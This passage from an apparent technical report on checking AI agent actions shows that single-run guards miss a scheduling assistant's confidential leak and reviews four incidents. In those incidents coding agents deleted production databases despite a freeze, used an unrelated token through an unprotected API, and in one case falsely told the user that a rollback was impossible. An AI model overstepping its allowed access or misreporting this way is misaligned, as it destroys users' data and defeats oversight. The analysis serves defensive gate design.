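| Task | Find a meeting time | Find a meeting time |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
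| Reason another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are acceptable, since each names a free slot. But the offer changes with the confidential reason, so someone who knows how the assistant behaves could infer that an interview is taking place. The rule that forbids this applies to every pair of runs t and t′:

if task(t) = task(t′) and allowed(t) = allowed(t′), then shared(t) = shared(t′).

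Here "allowed" is the information the purpose lets the assistant use (the free slots), and "shared" is the part of its message that matters to the policy. Computer scientists call a rule about sets of runs a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a 2-safety property if two runs are always enough to show a violation.

The main theorem is that a guard can't detect any violation of this rule if it looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A single run can be compared only with itself, and it necessarily shares the same things as itself, so on its own it complies. This is true of every possible run, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm, and the guard must accept them all.

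The theorem holds whatever the guard observes within the run and however it decides, so it also covers a gate that computes the resulting state and stores the run's entire history. Much of the result follows from the definition of a false alarm, so how much it matters in practice depends on how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. A guard could prevent the leak by blocking every message the assistant sends after reading the confidential reason, but then the assistant could never schedule a meeting.

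An operator who finds this unacceptable has to compare runs, for example by running the assistant once with the real calendar and once with the confidential reasons replaced, then checking whether it offers the same slot. Language models' outputs vary at random, so one mismatch may be due to chance. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can show with certainty, for every possible agent, whether the confidential information affects its output.

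A simpler solution is to show the assistant only the free and busy times, so it can't reveal why a time is busy. This replaces a rule about two runs with an invariant on the current state, "the scheduling agent cannot read event details", which a solver could test against the calendar's access policy. But the assistant then can't use the details for good purposes either, such as leaving a gap after a difficult interview.

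#### Experiments with nine judges and one frontier agent

Pandey and colleagues wrote a program that uses a solver to find the shortest run, or pair of runs, that passes every local check but breaks the global policy. They then turned the scheduling example into ten scenarios and showed each one three times to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the model judged | Cases it flagged, out of 30 |
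|---|---|
| The leaking example, one action at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi K2.6 |
| A harmless version, one action at a time | 0 for seven models, 1 for Kimi K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| An obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Both runs of the leaking example together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama 4 Maverick |

The models missed the leak because they saw only one run. They could recognise the obvious violation from one action, and most recognised the leak every time once they saw both runs. Llama did not always recognise it even then, which shows that a model can misjudge a case despite having the right information.

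Pandey and colleagues also examined six published guard designs, ranging from asking a person about each tool call to tracking how sensitive data flows through a program. The most capable designs could detect seven of eight classes of failure, but none compared one run with another. The researchers based these results on the published descriptions and did not run the software.

The leaking example is artificial, and there is little evidence that leading agents behave this way. In 80 scheduling runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never leaked the confidential reason, so the leak rate for that task is probably below 3.7%. An early analysis mistakenly reported a leak because its software counted a harmless difference in wording, although the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions. Anyone who compares runs has to define carefully which differences matter.

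### Four incidents on live systems

Documented incidents are a rough test of how much these gaps matter. The table shows whether a check on the resulting state could have prevented each incident.

| Incident | Was the harm visible in the resulting state? | Would a common invariant cover it? | Did the change meet an effective gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, "production data does not change during a freeze" | No |
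| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Yes | Yes, "no change deletes a production database" | No |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, if the checker knew what the volume held | No |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Perhaps only partway through | Yes, "the service stays available" | Unclear |

#### Replit

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development.

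The freeze required production to be the same before and after every change. This is one of the easiest rules to express, but nothing enforced it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from a gate that can stop the action. A freeze that exists only as an instruction to the agent is advisory. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

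The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. A state check would have missed this false statement because it changed nothing in the database. Lemkin could still have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent and stopped trying to recover it.

#### DataTalks.Club

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to set up another website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, spoke to Grigorev, who has also published his own account. Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes four steps:

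1. Grigorev had changed computers and left behind Terraform's record of existing resources. Terraform concluded that nothing existed, and the agent began creating everything again.
2. He stopped the agent and asked it to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current record with one that listed the production systems.
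4. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted everything on that record, including the database and the backups Grigorev could see.

Terraform can preview a deletion before carrying it out, and that preview would have listed the production database. A rule against deleting the database would have stopped the command even if nobody had noticed the mix-up with the records. The plan in step 1 is harder to catch because it only created resources. The same rule would have allowed it, even though it was based on a record that omitted the entire live system.

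The agent had permission to run these commands directly, so no gate checked either plan. After 24 hours, AWS restored the database from a backup that was not visible in Grigorev's account.

#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the production database.

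The incident counts as documented because Railway confirms the main facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and says that Railway later recovered all the data. He and Crane agree that the token could delete production data, but they disagree about whether Railway offered narrower ones. Crane, who had created the token to manage web addresses, says that all Railway tokens carry full authority. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available but that Railway did not make the choice clear.

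Railway already had something close to a gate in its dashboard, which lets users review a set of changes before applying them and delays deletions by 48 hours. The agent called an older API that skipped both protections and deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that API.

A gate on that route would also have needed an accurate record of the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the assumption is easy to make, and a checker whose data contained the same mistake would have approved the deletion.

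#### Kiro

The Kiro case only partly qualifies because its cause is disputed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* describes a Financial Times report, based on accounts from four unnamed people, of a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper said Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

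Amazon confirms an interruption but blames misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected one cost-reporting service in one region, and denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* quotes the company as saying an engineer used a role with broader permissions than expected.

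If the newspaper is right, a check on the final state alone might have passed the change. If someone deletes an environment and rebuilds it correctly, its settings are the same at the end as at the start, and the outage happens in between. To catch this, the gate would have had to test each intermediate state against a rule such as "at least one copy of the service is running". If Amazon is right, the problem was the role itself, and comparing its permissions with an upper limit could have revealed the problem before anyone used the role. Both accounts could be true. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

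#### Unsafe conditions before the deletion

In the three undisputed cases, a very simple rule would have been enough, and the main failure was that nothing enforced it. More sophisticated invariants would not have stopped a change that bypassed the gate.

A state check could still have helped earlier, because some of these systems were already in an unsafe state before the agent acted. At DataTalks.Club, one command removed both the database and its visible backups. At PocketOS, deleting the volume also appeared to delete its backups. Jarmak describes the problem as keeping the original data and the recovery data within reach of the same failure. An operator can turn this into an invariant: "no credential that can delete a production database can also delete all its backups." A regular scan could test that rule against the live system, whether or not the deletion itself would go through a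 gate.

A search for paths to sensitive permissions, like the one in the section on administrator rights, would show that anyone who holds PocketOS's token can delete production data, but would miss the copy of the token in a file on a developer's machine unless the checker also scanned for stored credentials.

Four incidents are too few to show how often each kind of miss occurs. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Deletions are also more likely to become news because the owner notices them at once. A leak like the one in the scheduling example would leave nothing for the owner to notice, so published incidents probably make state checks look more complete than they are.

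### The cost of refusing legitimate work

A gate can avoid many misses by refusing whatever it can't judge, but refusals have a cost too. Let p be the probability that a change is harmful, H the cost of admitting a harmful change and c the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c / (c + H).

If the harm would be 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the gate should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above about 1 in 10,000. If it would be only ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Krentsel and colleagues similarly recommend putting more effort into checking riskier changes. Automated tests that take little effort can be enough for routine changes, while changes that are hard to reverse should get more realistic tests and more human attention.

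These thresholds assume that people keep obeying the gate, which becomes less likely when most refusals are mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a month, one of them harmful. A gate that catches the harmful change and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest will refuse about 21 changes, 20 of them harmless. After overriding several mistaken refusals, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be mistaken too.

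Some users avoid these interruptions by removing the check. Nolan reports that some programmers let Claude Code take more actions without asking, partly because it saves time. The Daily WTF, a website about programming mistakes, points out that some tools ask for approval of every action until the user adds them to a list of trusted tools. It suggests that PocketOS had turned off protections in this way, though Crane does not mention doing so.

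After his own incident, Grigorev stopped letting his agent run commands or write files in his Terraform work. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. This would have prevented the deletion, but it gives up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A gate that automatically refused deletions of production data and allowed routine changes would save more of that time.

Exceptions can weaken a rule more gradually. Suppose a company exempts one bucket from "no public buckets" to publish files for a product launch. A year later, an agent copies customer invoices into the same bucket. The exemption still applies, so the gate admits the upload. In effect, the company has replaced its invariant I(s) with "I(s) or the bucket is on the exempt list", and each new exemption permits more states.

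A safer exemption names the files that may be public and has an expiry date. A scheduled scan has to check for files that are still public after that date. The gate should treat a new exemption as a change to its rules and require approval from someone other than the agent. If staff keep requesting the same exemption, the rule is probably wrong, and a narrower rule will be easier to enforce than a growing list of exemptions.

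Precise rules can reduce both kinds of error. The running total that Pandey and colleagues tested stopped all the excessive disclosures without blocking any harmless run, because it measured what the user cared about. But each of the two harmless groups had only 60 runs, so the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as 4.9% in either group.

Operators can also reduce H by making changes easier to reverse. With Railway's 48-hour delay, an agent that deletes a volume does not immediately destroy its data, so the gate can admit more deletions. The delay causes problems for scripts that rely on immediate deletion, and it only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. It does not protect against disclosure.
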